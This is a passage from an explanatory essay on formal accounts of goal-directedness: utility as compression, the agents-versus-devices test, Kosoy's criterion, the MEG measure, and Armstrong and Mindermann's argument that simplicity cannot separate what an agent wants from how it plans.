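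Millidge and colleagues suggest that the divergence objective explains a result from psychology. When one option pays off 90% of the time and the other 10%, people often choose the second option about 10% of the time, although always choosing the first would earn more. Someone minimizing divergence would do this if her desire distribution gave the two options 90% and 10%. A distribution of 70% and 30% would predict different choices, so the explanation needs an independent reason to expect 90% and 10%. Without one, we could explain any choice frequencies by putting them into the desire distribution.

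*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) accepts the general version of this point. In its framework, an agent reduces the divergence between what actually happens and a target distribution by changing its beliefs to fit the world (perception) or changing the world to fit its beliefs (action). The paper derives many of the objectives in machine learning from different choices of target. It also notes that the framework can describe any system that has settled down, because we can take the system's actual distribution as the target. That target gives a divergence of zero and is the counterpart of the trivial utility function.

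To represent ordinary expected reward, the framework must use as its target the probabilities that the agent's own behavior produces, multiplied by the exponential of the reward. Those probabilities cancel the entropy term. But the target then changes whenever the agent's behavior does, so it no longer describes a fixed state of the world that the agent is trying to reach.

### Utility as log probability

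Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information*, had already derived the formula that links utility to probability, but from axioms. The axioms are that rewards are real numbers, that the reward for two events together is the reward for the first plus the reward for the second given the first, and that more probable events have higher rewards. By the second axiom, the reward for coffee and a croissant is the reward for coffee plus the reward for a croissant once you have the coffee. Probabilities of joint events multiply and rewards add, so the reward must be a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability.

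They also prove that we can turn any list of desirabilities with an upper limit into rewards of this kind by rescaling it and adding a constant. Their scale factor is free, like Wentworth's. (If the list is infinite, the exponentials must also have a finite sum, which an upper limit doesn't guarantee. No probability distribution can treat infinitely many outcomes as equally likely.)

The third axiom is the most questionable. It makes sense if the probabilities come from an agent that can bring about the outcomes it prefers, but Ortega and Braun also apply it to other systems. In one of their examples, an agent predicts the tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and heads is more desirable than tails only because it is more common. As the agent learns the bias, its expected reward rises toward the negative of the coin's entropy, which is about 0.33 nats (0.47 bits).

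Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, relies on the same equivalence. In this theory, an organism chooses plans with low "expected free energy". Wentworth guessed that Friston had probably already discovered the equivalence, and a commenter compared the formulas. One of the two terms in expected free energy is exactly Wentworth's expected code length, with Friston's preference distribution as M2. The other term subtracts the information the organism expects to gain, so the organism also has a reason to explore.

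*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) questions why utility should match probability at all. Someone born into poverty may be very likely to lack basic goods, but this doesn't make the lack desirable. If we avoid the problem by stipulating that the "probabilities" are really preferences, the theory makes distinctive predictions only if the brain approximates the calculation in a particular way or has particular circuits for it. Leon Lang, who reviewed Wentworth's post, asked why people don't sit in a dark room if they only want a predictable world. He tentatively answered that they first predict a desirable world and then bring it about. That amounts to giving dark rooms a low probability in M2, so the explanation depends on what M2 contains.

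### Unbounded utilities

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how the equivalence could hold for goals such as making paperclips, since the number of paperclips has no upper limit but a code can't be shorter than zero bits. Shah replied in Wentworth's defense that a world that can hold more paperclips is larger, so it takes more bits to describe before the agent has done anything. If at most 10 paperclips are possible, the description might shrink from 100 bits to 1. If 10¹⁰⁰ are possible, it might shrink from 10¹⁰¹ bits to 1. The saving is about ten bits per paperclip in both cases.

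This works for any finite limit. For an unlimited number of paperclips, Wentworth proposed taking a series of finite cases with increasing limits. Every code length then goes to infinity, but the differences between them stay finite, so we can still say that one outcome takes two bits more than another. He gave the same answer to a commenter who wanted a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible and pointed out that code lengths can't keep getting shorter forever. The solution is mathematically sound, but for paperclips the relative code length is just the number of paperclips times a negative constant. This is the original utility function with its sign reversed and its units changed, so the code adds no information.

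### How many bits a preference is worth

The commenter localdeity objected to the idea that optimizing means compressing. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and an agent hates a random quarter of the 2¹⁰⁰ states and likes all the rest equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits. Moving from a random state to a liked one matters to the agent, but it shortens the description by less than half a bit.

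Wentworth considered this a strength of his account, because the agent is easy to satisfy and satisfying it will probably require little sacrifice from other agents. He added that utilities have no absolute size, since multiplying them all by 0.00001 changes no preference, whereas compression gives us a meaningful way to call a change large or small.

He treats bits as an absolute unit, but his equation doesn't support this. If expected utility rises by some amount, the expected code length falls by that amount divided by a, and we can choose a freely. In localdeity's example, moving from a hated state to a liked one saves 10 bits if a = 0.1 and a million bits if a is one millionth. The 0.42-bit difference between 99.58 and 100 doesn't depend on a, but it measures how rare the liked states are, not the code length that the agent minimizes.

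Localdeity also argued that shrinking the set of states is a poor measure of effort. Suppose a wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and one person wants ten heavy rocks in the bottom row while another wants them in the top row. Each goal allows only one arrangement, so the set shrinks by the same amount, but filling the top row takes more lifting. Wentworth replied that the energy could have been used to shorten descriptions elsewhere, so we should count that lost opportunity too. Localdeity answered that a charged battery has far fewer possible states than the waste heat it turns into, so spending energy can enlarge the set of states, by an amount that has little to do with what people would call effort. Wentworth's reply is reasonable if we know what else the agent wants to use its energy for, but we would have to learn that from the utility function for the rest of the world, so the number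 of bits isn't an independent measure of effort.

### Limits on M2

The proof works for every utility function on a finite set of outcomes, including trivial ones. In the button example, each of the 128 policies has a trivial utility function that assigns 1 to four histories and 0 to the other 28. With a = 1, M2 gives each of the four histories a probability of 1/18 and each of the others 1/36. The policy's history then takes 4.17 bits to describe, while the history under any other policy takes at least 4.42 bits on average. So each policy gives the shortest description of the world under its own M2, and "the agent minimizes description length" excludes none of them.

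The equivalence also implies nothing about what is inside the agent. Wentworth told a commenter that neither M1 nor M2 is the optimizer's own model, and that there may not be an optimizer at all. A stone rolling to the bottom of a valley shortens the description of its position if M2 gives low positions a high probability. Wentworth hoped to show that a system can shorten descriptions only so far before it needs knowledge of its surroundings. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof that systems which steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contain a world model and a search process. He noted at the time that Wentworth had not yet proved this. Such a theorem would be a substantive claim about the inside of these systems, but the equivalence alone is not enough to prove it.

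"Description length" can also mislead. Wentworth's agent shortens the description of the world given M2, but this leaves out the description of M2 itself, which may be enormous. We can turn a program for u into a program for M2 by adding the number a and a few lines that take exponentials and rescale them. We can go back to u by taking a logarithm and using the same scale. So M2 is about as complex as the utility function, apart from the bits needed to specify a. In localdeity's example, listing the hated states would take about 10³⁰ bits, while describing the state of the world takes only 100.

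To get predictions, we have to restrict M2. For the button presser, we could require M2 to treat the coin tosses as fair and each press as independent, with the same probability p of being left. If p is above 1/2, left presses have shorter codes, so the only policy that minimizes the description length is "always press left"; if p is below 1/2, it is "always press right". Except when p = 1/2, where all policies tie, the hypothesis now allows only two of the 128 policies. But we could get the same two by requiring utility to be proportional to the number of times the agent presses one particular button.

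## Attributing a goal when it compresses behavior

Wentworth's code describes the world that an agent brings about. We could instead count the bits needed to describe what the agent does, and say that the agent has a goal to the extent that mentioning the goal saves bits. Unlike with a simplicity prior on utility functions alone, we could then also conclude that a system has no goal.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of predicting a system. We can work from the laws of physics and the system's makeup, which he called the "physical stance", or we can treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires, which he called the "intentional stance". He held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he connected this to compression by arguing that data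 contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

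### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into hypotheses they could compare using Bayes' rule. Their test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The experimenter can dictate its moves, so the method can use only the triangle's path as evidence.

- The device hypothesis says that the triangle reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, so picking out one deterministic device takes 48 bits.
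- The agent hypothesis says that the triangle wants to reach one of the four balloons. It takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε.

The device and agent hypotheses each start with a probability of one half. The method calculates the probability of the observed path under the device hypothesis by averaging over all devices, and under the agent hypothesis by averaging over all four goals and all values of ε. If a triangle makes the uniquely best move 25 times in a row, describing those moves under the agent hypothesis takes about 6.7 bits, with 2 bits for the goal and 4.7 for learning that ε is low. Listing the moves without any hypothesis takes 2 bits per step, or 50 bits.

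The table gives the results, converted from natural logarithms to bits.

| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | about 4 in a billion |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
| Following the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 | less than 1 in 10 million |
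| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 | almost 100% |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

The slow path counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach, which outweighed the detours as evidence. For the path with two targets, Orseau and colleagues let the goal change, with a probability that falls over time. With a fixed goal, the agent hypothesis would have needed 132.9 bits, and the path would have counted as a device's.

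The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two hypotheses. The method assigns a 92% probability to the triangle being a device, but neither hypothesis describes the path in fewer than the 200 bits needed to list its moves. This failure to compress the path is a reason to withhold both labels, and the posterior probability alone doesn't show it.

### How much the four goals matter

The experiments give the four goals equal weight. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues propose a simplicity prior over all computable devices and another over all computable reward functions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as using a simplicity prior over utility functions, which is true of the proposal but not of the experiments.

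If the triangle that runs in circles can have only four goals, most of its moves count as errors under the agent hypothesis. With all reward functions available, the hypothesis can include the trivial utility function, which is only a few lines of code longer than the device's description. If those lines take 10 bits, the probability that the triangle is an agent rises from 4 in a billion to about 1 in 1,000. Watching it run in circles for another year wouldn't change that probability, because the agent and device hypotheses now make the same predictions.

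Orseau and colleagues also identify a problem with letting a device be any program. The program could itself contain a planner and a goal, so the agent hypothesis can never beat the device hypothesis by more than the length of the planner. They suggest a "speed prior" for devices, which also penalizes programs that take a long time to run. But the agent hypothesis carries no penalty for planning, so it might then be favored too easily. To compensate, they suggest giving an n-bit utility function a weight of 2⁻²ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ.

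Counting the utility function's bits twice would handle the case of the circling triangle. If its device takes 20 bits and its trivial utility function takes 30, the agent hypothesis now takes 60 bits and loses to the device hypothesis by 40. A goal such as "reach this cell" still takes few bits, 13 instead of 6.6. But if someone's values took a million bits to describe, the agent hypothesis would have to save another million bits before it could win, so the correction makes it harder to recognize agents with complicated goals.

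### Kosoy's criterion

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wants a theory that can tell which systems are agents without assuming what they want. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she gives two uses for it: learning what people value by treating them as agents, and studying how agents arise by accident, for example through evolution. Her criterion asks how rare it is to do as well on a utility function U as policy π does:

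g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well on U as π).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10 bits. The policy's score for U is then

g(π | U) − K(U).

We should therefore attribute a goal to an agent only if its policy's success at that goal is surprising by more bits than it takes to describe the goal. The criterion also gives each utility function the agent might have a probability proportional to 2 to the power of that function's score.

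Suppose a 10-by-10 maze has only one route between any two cells, and an agent takes the shortest route to the northeast corner from everywhere. Only one direction is right in each of the other 99 cells. If a random policy picks one of four directions uniformly in each cell, it does as well as the agent with probability 2⁻¹⁹⁸. Specifying the corner takes 6.6 bits, so the score is 198 − 6.6, or about 191 bits.

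But random tables give absurd results in other cases. An agent that always presses the left button 30 times, with a coin toss between presses, has over a billion decision points. Only one table does as well on this agent's trivial utility function, so g is over a billion bits. The function is very short, so the agent gets an enormous score even though it has no goal. One reader of a summary of Kosoy's proposal saw a similar problem for people. If a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify her brain, the criterion would imply that she wants to do exactly what a copy of her brain would do.

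To avoid this, random policies must come from a simplicity prior as well. A policy with a description of K(π) bits then has a probability of at least about 2 to the power of −K(π). The policy does as well as itself on any utility function, so, ignoring constants,

g(π | U) ≤ K(π).

"Always press left" is too short a policy to score highly under any utility function. For a random table with a billion entries, the trivial utility function explains about a billion bits but also takes about a billion bits to specify. In general, the trivial utility function explains at most K(π) bits and takes about K(π) bits to specify, so its score is about zero.

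A commenter on an earlier version of the criterion objected that we can turn any policy into a utility function with little overhead. Kosoy replied that little overhead isn't enough. For a high score, the utility function must be much shorter than the policy. This test is stricter than the comparison of agents and devices, where a tie leaves the question open.

Kosoy's criterion is also stricter than asking whether the policy is short. *Goals and short descriptions* connects goal-directedness with low Kolmogorov complexity, on the grounds that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can be described briefly by its training algorithm and reward. That distinguishes a trained agent from a random table, but not from an agent that always presses left. Under Kosoy's criterion, a short policy counts against having a goal, because any goal it achieves can be achieved with a short policy. In an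 empty room, for example, "go north to the wall, then east" reaches the northeast corner from anywhere, so an agent that gets there scores very low.

### Why explicit planners score low

We can describe a perfect agent as "the best policy for U, given these beliefs". This takes K(U) bits, plus the bits for the beliefs and a constant for the word "best". Kosoy's earlier version also subtracted a penalty for the beliefs, based on how far they were from a general simplicity prior. This left the agent with a score of only the constant, so Kosoy at first concluded that plain description length could not work. She later noticed that this problem can be avoided. The general simplicity prior includes every computable environment and cannot itself be computed, so no program can carry out the description. An agent that did would have an infinite score, since no computable policy could match it.

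Real agents are computable, though, and a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argued that some very capable ones would score badly. The example is a general planning program that gets closer to the best policy the longer it runs, and that runs for a huge number of steps specified by a short formula. The program's description contains U, the planner and the formula, so its score for U can't be much more than the combined length of the planner and the formula, which are both short.

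Kosoy accepted the point and called the version without computing limits a toy model. A realistic version would count computing resources as well as description length. One such measure counts the length of a policy's program, the time and memory the policy uses while running, and the time and memory needed to prepare it, a step comparable to training. The measure uses the logarithm of each time, so searching through all n-bit strings adds about as much to the total as writing n bits into the program.

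This helps, but the result depends on the penalty for running time. Suppose that a 2,400-bit program could find perfect chess moves by a search of 10⁵⁰ steps. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the search adds only 166 bits. The program does at least as well as any other player, so no player could score more than about 2,600 bits for having the goal of winning. If each doubling adds a million bits, the limit rises to over 166 million. Kosoy leaves the penalties open, so we have to choose them before we can say how strongly a chess program is directed at winning.

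The AlphaGo example has the same problem. The network's weights form a long list, but a program that repeats the training from the same data and random seed would reproduce them, and might be much shorter than the list. The goal "win at Go" saves many bits only if the complexity measure also counts the time this training takes.

### Comparing with random behavior

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's decisions if we assume that it is pursuing a utility function than if we guess at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To compute it:

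1. Choose a utility function U and the decisions to explain.
2. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. When there is a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions.
3. Use the policy from this set that best predicts the system's decisions.
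4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing uniformly, measured by the average log probability.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, and the average log probability of its moves is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats (one bit), the most a single two-way decision can provide.

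Because MEG fits β to the behavior, doubling the mouse's utilities doesn't change its score. If we fixed β at 1, doubling them would raise the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, although its preferences would be the same. MEG is zero for any utility function whose value the decisions cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the full 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say that we could give such a mouse a negative score, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

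When we don't know the system's goal, MacDermott and colleagues choose some target variables and take the highest MEG that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, they effectively have three functions to try, one that is higher when the mouse gets the cheese, one that is higher when it doesn't, and one that is the same either way. MEG includes no penalty for longer functions, so considering more of them can never lower the score.

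Only the choice of target, therefore, excludes trivial goals. In the earlier example with three button presses and two coin tosses, if the target is the whole history, each of the 128 policies is the unique optimum of its trivial utility function, so each scores the maximum of 3 bits. If the target is the number of left presses, "always press left" and "always press right" still score 3 bits, but a policy that presses left after heads and right after tails scores lower.

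MEG can fail to detect a goal when the target is too narrow. Suppose an assistant gets a random instruction to go left or right and always obeys. If the target is only where it ends up, the assistant goes left half the time and right half the time, so attributing a preference between places doesn't help us predict its behavior, and its MEG is zero. If the target also includes the instruction, its MEG rises to one bit. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction for all agents that follow instructions, and the same would apply to language models that act on users' requests.

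### What limits the utility functions

The versions differ both in what they compare a goal with and in which goals they allow.

| Version | Compares the goal with | Limit on utility functions | Result for the trivial utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues, experiments | Reactive devices | Four chosen goals | Excluded from the start |
| Orseau and colleagues, general proposal | All computable devices | Length | Loses by a few bits |
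| Kosoy | Policies weighted by simplicity | Length | Scores about zero |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Random actions | Chosen target variables | Can get the highest score if the target is the whole history |

Choosing the class of utility functions in advance gives clear answers in small examples, but it requires us to know roughly what the system might want. We can apply a length penalty to any function, but it gives clear answers only if we also require the goal to be much shorter than the behavior it explains.

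McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start from an "as-if agent", a system whose effects on its environment roughly match the rational decisions of an agent with certain beliefs and goals. They replace utility with a simpler kind of goal, treating the agent as trying to make a goal event as probable as possible. This removes questions about the scale of utilities, but it still allows trivial goals. For example, any policy maximizes the probability of the event "the history is one that this policy could produce", because it gives that event a probability of 1.

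In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld combined the intentional stance with Bayes' theorem for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed local rules. His approach starts from the physics of a small world, without a predefined list of actions and observations. MacDermott and colleagues note that he did not consider specific models of behavior. Calculating the most probable utility function requires such a model, because Bayes' theorem uses the probability of the behavior given each utility function.

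### Thermostats and inner structure

A common objection is that thermostats have goals by this standard. Orseau and colleagues accept this to a degree, since their thermostat is equally well described as an agent or a device. Under Kosoy's criterion, a thermostat's policy is so short that its score must be close to zero. Under MEG, its score can be high. If a thermostat decides once a minute whether to heat, and always makes the uniquely best choice for keeping the room at its setting, it scores one bit per decision, or 1,440 bits a day. The mouse that always finds its cheese scores one bit in total. The thermostat's simple mechanical description doesn't lower its score, because MEG compares the goal only with random behavior. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this result because they call goal-directedness a critical aspect of agency, not the whole of it. But then a high score doesn't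 distinguish something like a thermostat from something like a person.

A more serious objection is that a goal can compress behavior without being represented anywhere inside the system. Someone could run a planner on a maze, copy its answers into a table, and build a robot that only looks up its moves in the table. The robot would take the same path as the planner, so Orseau and colleagues' method would give both the same probability of being an agent. Dennett would reply that the attribution is justified as long as it helps us predict the robot. AlphaGo's policy network supports his view, since knowing that it plays to win is useful even though the network doesn't search.

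As in the earlier maze, the two machines would behave differently if we moved a wall, so a measure that used the complete policy would give them different scores. In practice, we see only a few paths and have to guess the rest of the policy. The objection is therefore strongest when we want to predict a system in circumstances unlike those we have observed, and then it would help to examine the system's internal workings.

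Some definitions do consider a system's internal workings. Virgo and colleagues (2021) and Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether we can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about hidden features of its environment. Kosoy has extended her criterion to agents that are part of the physical world. In that version, an agent's policy includes how it uses the computer it runs on, so two programs that behave the same way but compute differently can get different scores.

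Even if compression can show that a system has a goal, several goals may compress its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as for the target. An agent that cares about next week must therefore also appear to care about tomorrow. This lets us detect goals without looking far ahead, but a high score for money doesn't show whether the agent wants money for its own sake.

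Kosoy conjectured that a policy with a high enough score has an essentially unique utility function. A commenter asked whether we could change the utility of a strange Go position from −1 to −1.01 without affecting the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because we can set utility to zero after any action the policy never takes, but suggested it could be repaired. A simplicity prior favors the unmodified function. If describing the change takes 50 bits, the modified function gets 2⁵⁰ times less weight. But that preference comes entirely from the prior, because nothing the agent does could distinguish the two functions. Kosoy still expects we can infer utility functions from behavior, and disagrees with Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argue that behavior alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it plans.

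## Why simplicity does not separate what an agent wants from how it plans

Most of the measures in the previous section assume that an agent with a given goal usually takes one of the better actions for achieving it. People systematically depart from this, so we can't infer their goals from their choices without also knowing how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer both at once by looking for the simplest combination that fits, even if we know everything the person would ever do.

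### Planners and rewards

Suppose a woman can have cake or salad at her office canteen, and always chooses cake. She may like cake, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation every day.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a planner to describe how someone pursues a reward. A planner is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, whether it is perfectly rational, biased or perverse. Their reward functions assign a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and their policies are deterministic. A planner p and a reward function R form a compatible pair for the policy π if p(R) = π.

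They also assume we already know the whole policy. We know what the woman would do if the canteen doubled the price of cake, moved it to another floor or ran out of salad, so watching her longer would teach us nothing.

Their no-free-lunch theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. It then returns π for R in particular. (The theorem has a second half: if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. This is true by definition.)

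So the policy excludes no reward function. If we treat all planners as equally probable, it doesn't even favor one reward function over another. Suppose the woman prefers cake, prefers salad or is indifferent, and her only possible policies are "always cake" and "always salad". A planner picks one of the two policies for each of the three reward functions, so there are 2³ = 8 planners. Whichever reward function she has, four of the eight make her take cake, so seeing her take it doesn't change our credences about her reward function. To learn anything about her preferences, we have to first believe that some planners are more likely than others.

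Even when we know the planner, several reward functions can explain the same behavior, but watching an optimal agent in enough different environments removes much of that ambiguity. Watching more environments doesn't help when we don't know the planner, because a planner can ignore the reward in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

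### Four readings of one lunch

The table gives four pairs that all predict cake.

| Reading | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | Best choice by this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Salad |
| Creature without preferences | 0 | 0 | Always takes cake | Either |
| Healthy eater who gives in | 0 | 1 | Takes whatever tastes better now | Salad |

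The first three are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can build mechanically from any policy. Let R_π be the trivial utility function of π. Let p_g be the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and let p_π be the planner that always returns π. For any planner p, define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R). The three pairs are then:

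- (p_π, 0), an agent that follows π and wants nothing;
- (p_g, R_π), an agent that wants to do exactly what it does;
- (−p_g, −R_π), an agent that hates everything it does and always does what it hates most.

The last pair works because −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

The rational cake-lover is degenerate, even though plenty of people do love cake, because the same recipe applies to everything else the woman does. If she drops her tray, R_π gives her a point for dropping it.

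All four readings would work equally well for deciding how much cake to bake. But an assistant that orders her lunch and tries to give her what she wants would act differently depending on which reading it used. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by regret, which is how much less total reward the assistant's policy earns than the best policy would. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible.

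The canteen example shows where the half comes from. With rewards between −1 and 1, the worst mistake is ordering a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2 points. An assistant that always orders cake could lose that much, but one that tosses a coin loses at most 1 point on average, and no other rule has a lower worst-case average.

This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including ones that no human has. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, also thought the no-free-lunch result added little to Everitt's, and advised the two researchers to emphasize their result about simplicity.

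### Adding a simplicity prior

No-free-lunch theorems usually lose their force once we favor simple hypotheses. Suppose, then, that we put a simplicity prior on the pairs. The earlier limits on the complexity of a policy and its utility function have counterparts here. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so

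K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c₁ and K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of these instructions.

So no compatible pair can be more than c₁ + c₂ bits shorter than a degenerate one. Suppose the woman's policy takes a million bits and each constant is 50. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,950 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,050. If an accurate account of her tastes and weaknesses took 1,000,500 bits, it would get at most 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ times the weight of each degenerate pair. More evidence can't change that ratio, because all the pairs make the same predictions.

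The constants depend on the description language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result fails in a language built to express the correct pair as the single symbol "0". They limit their claim to languages in which steps like "apply the planner to the reward" are short.

Even in a reasonable language, the two inequalities don't rule out the correct pair being 100 bits shorter than the degenerate ones. That gap is tiny next to a million bits, but under a simplicity prior it is a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which would give the correct pair nearly all the weight. The NIPS reviewer made a related complaint that the draft only guaranteed that the degenerate pairs were among the N simplest, where N grew exponentially with a constant that had no stated upper limit. So the case against simplicity also requires the correct pair to be longer than the degenerate ones, not just close to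 them in length.

The argument about signs has less of this weakness. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), which differs only by two minus signs. So even if a search for short pairs found exactly what the woman wants, a pair with the opposite reward function would be only slightly longer. If the two minus signs took 10 bits, the prior would favor the correct pair by 1,024 to 1. Those are decent odds, but they depend entirely on how many bits a minus sign takes.

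A comment in the thread *it is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions* suggests that reversing both what an agent wants and how it plans might add no complexity. Suppose one chess program looks for the move with the highest score, and a second negates all the scores and looks for the lowest. If the second ran on a computer with the opposite convention for which bit marks a number as negative, the two programs could be the same string of bits. A full description of the machine's physical workings would then fit both readings equally well.

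### Other measures of simplicity

We could try to exclude the degenerate pairs by also counting running time. The greedy planner looks wasteful because it has to run the policy once for each available action to evaluate R_π. With four actions, that is four runs instead of one. A measure that adds the logarithm of the running time increases the penalty by only 2 bits, but one that adds the running time itself could increase it much more.

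Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra running time by giving the planner the source code of the reward function. The planner checks whether the code has the form "run this policy, then return 1 if the action matches". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and returns the action it gives. For each reward function, the planner still returns the same policy as before, but the pair now takes barely longer to run than the policy alone. The planner that ignores the reward does not need this change.

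Penalizing the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because the creature without preferences has the simplest possible reward function and the cake-lover has about the simplest possible planner. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow combinations of them. We could divide the states into two groups by some simple rule, treat the agent as a creature without preferences in one group and as a greedy maximizer of R_π in the other, and choose the rule so that planner and reward are about equally complex. For example, the woman might have no preferences on weekdays, while at weekends she would want to do whatever she does.

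### Is the correct pair longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to think that an accurate planner-reward pair for a human is longer than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture because they have no formal definition of an accurate pair. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgments about what is rational.

Their first reason is that such a pair contains a great deal of information about biases. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgment. A reasonable pair would have to imply how large this effect is for each product and each person, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We could then use the pair to calculate how much the person loses through her biases in every possible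 situation. The same calculation is trivial for a degenerate pair. The cake-lover and the creature without preferences never lose anything, and the cake-hater loses one point at every step.

People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and that people differ on which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Even the order of questions on a survey can affect how people assess their own values. If the line between values and biases depends on who draws it, then a particular pair of planner and utility function contains information about that person that isn't in the policy.

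Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behavior, and nobody has found one that works. Economists often assume that people want what they choose, but a student who fails an exam she could have passed didn't necessarily want to fail.

One NIPS reviewer at first called the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading the researchers' response. Another complained that the paper was about human irrationality but included no experiments with humans.

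### Kokotajlo's objection from physics

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by combining laws L with initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This explanation has degenerate versions too. In one, the initial conditions are empty and the laws state that E happens. In another, the initial conditions are E and the laws leave them unchanged. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of E. The real laws and initial conditions are complicated, they contain information that E alone doesn't, and physicists haven't finished finding them. So if Armstrong and Mindermann were right, simplicity couldn't help us find the laws of physics either, which few philosophers of science would accept.

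Kokotajlo also thought that the three reasons did not support their conclusion. They suggest that the correct pair is complicated, but a very complicated pair could still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy consists of her real planner applied to her real reward function, and takes a million bits. The degenerate pairs must contain the policy, so they contain this program plus a few extra lines. They would all be longer than the correct pair, so we could use a simplicity prior to find her real preferences.

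Armstrong answered with a comparison to compressed files. One file unpacks to a picture, and another unpacks to the same picture plus a second, complicated one. Unless the second picture is easy to work out from the first, the second file must be larger. The policy is the first picture and the woman's biases are the second. Kokotajlo said that this assumes what Armstrong needs to show. If the shortest way to produce her behavior already involves working out her biases, including the second picture adds almost nothing to the file. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but pointed out that there would then have to be some simple way to get from her policy to her biases, and that nobody has found one.

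Kokotajlo's point seems right as far as it goes, and the failure to find a simple method is weak evidence against him. If he is right, one such method is "find the shortest program for this policy, then see how it divides into a planner and a reward". Most of this method is very short to state, but nobody could carry it out, because no algorithm can find shortest programs in general. We would therefore expect centuries of failure whether or not he is right.

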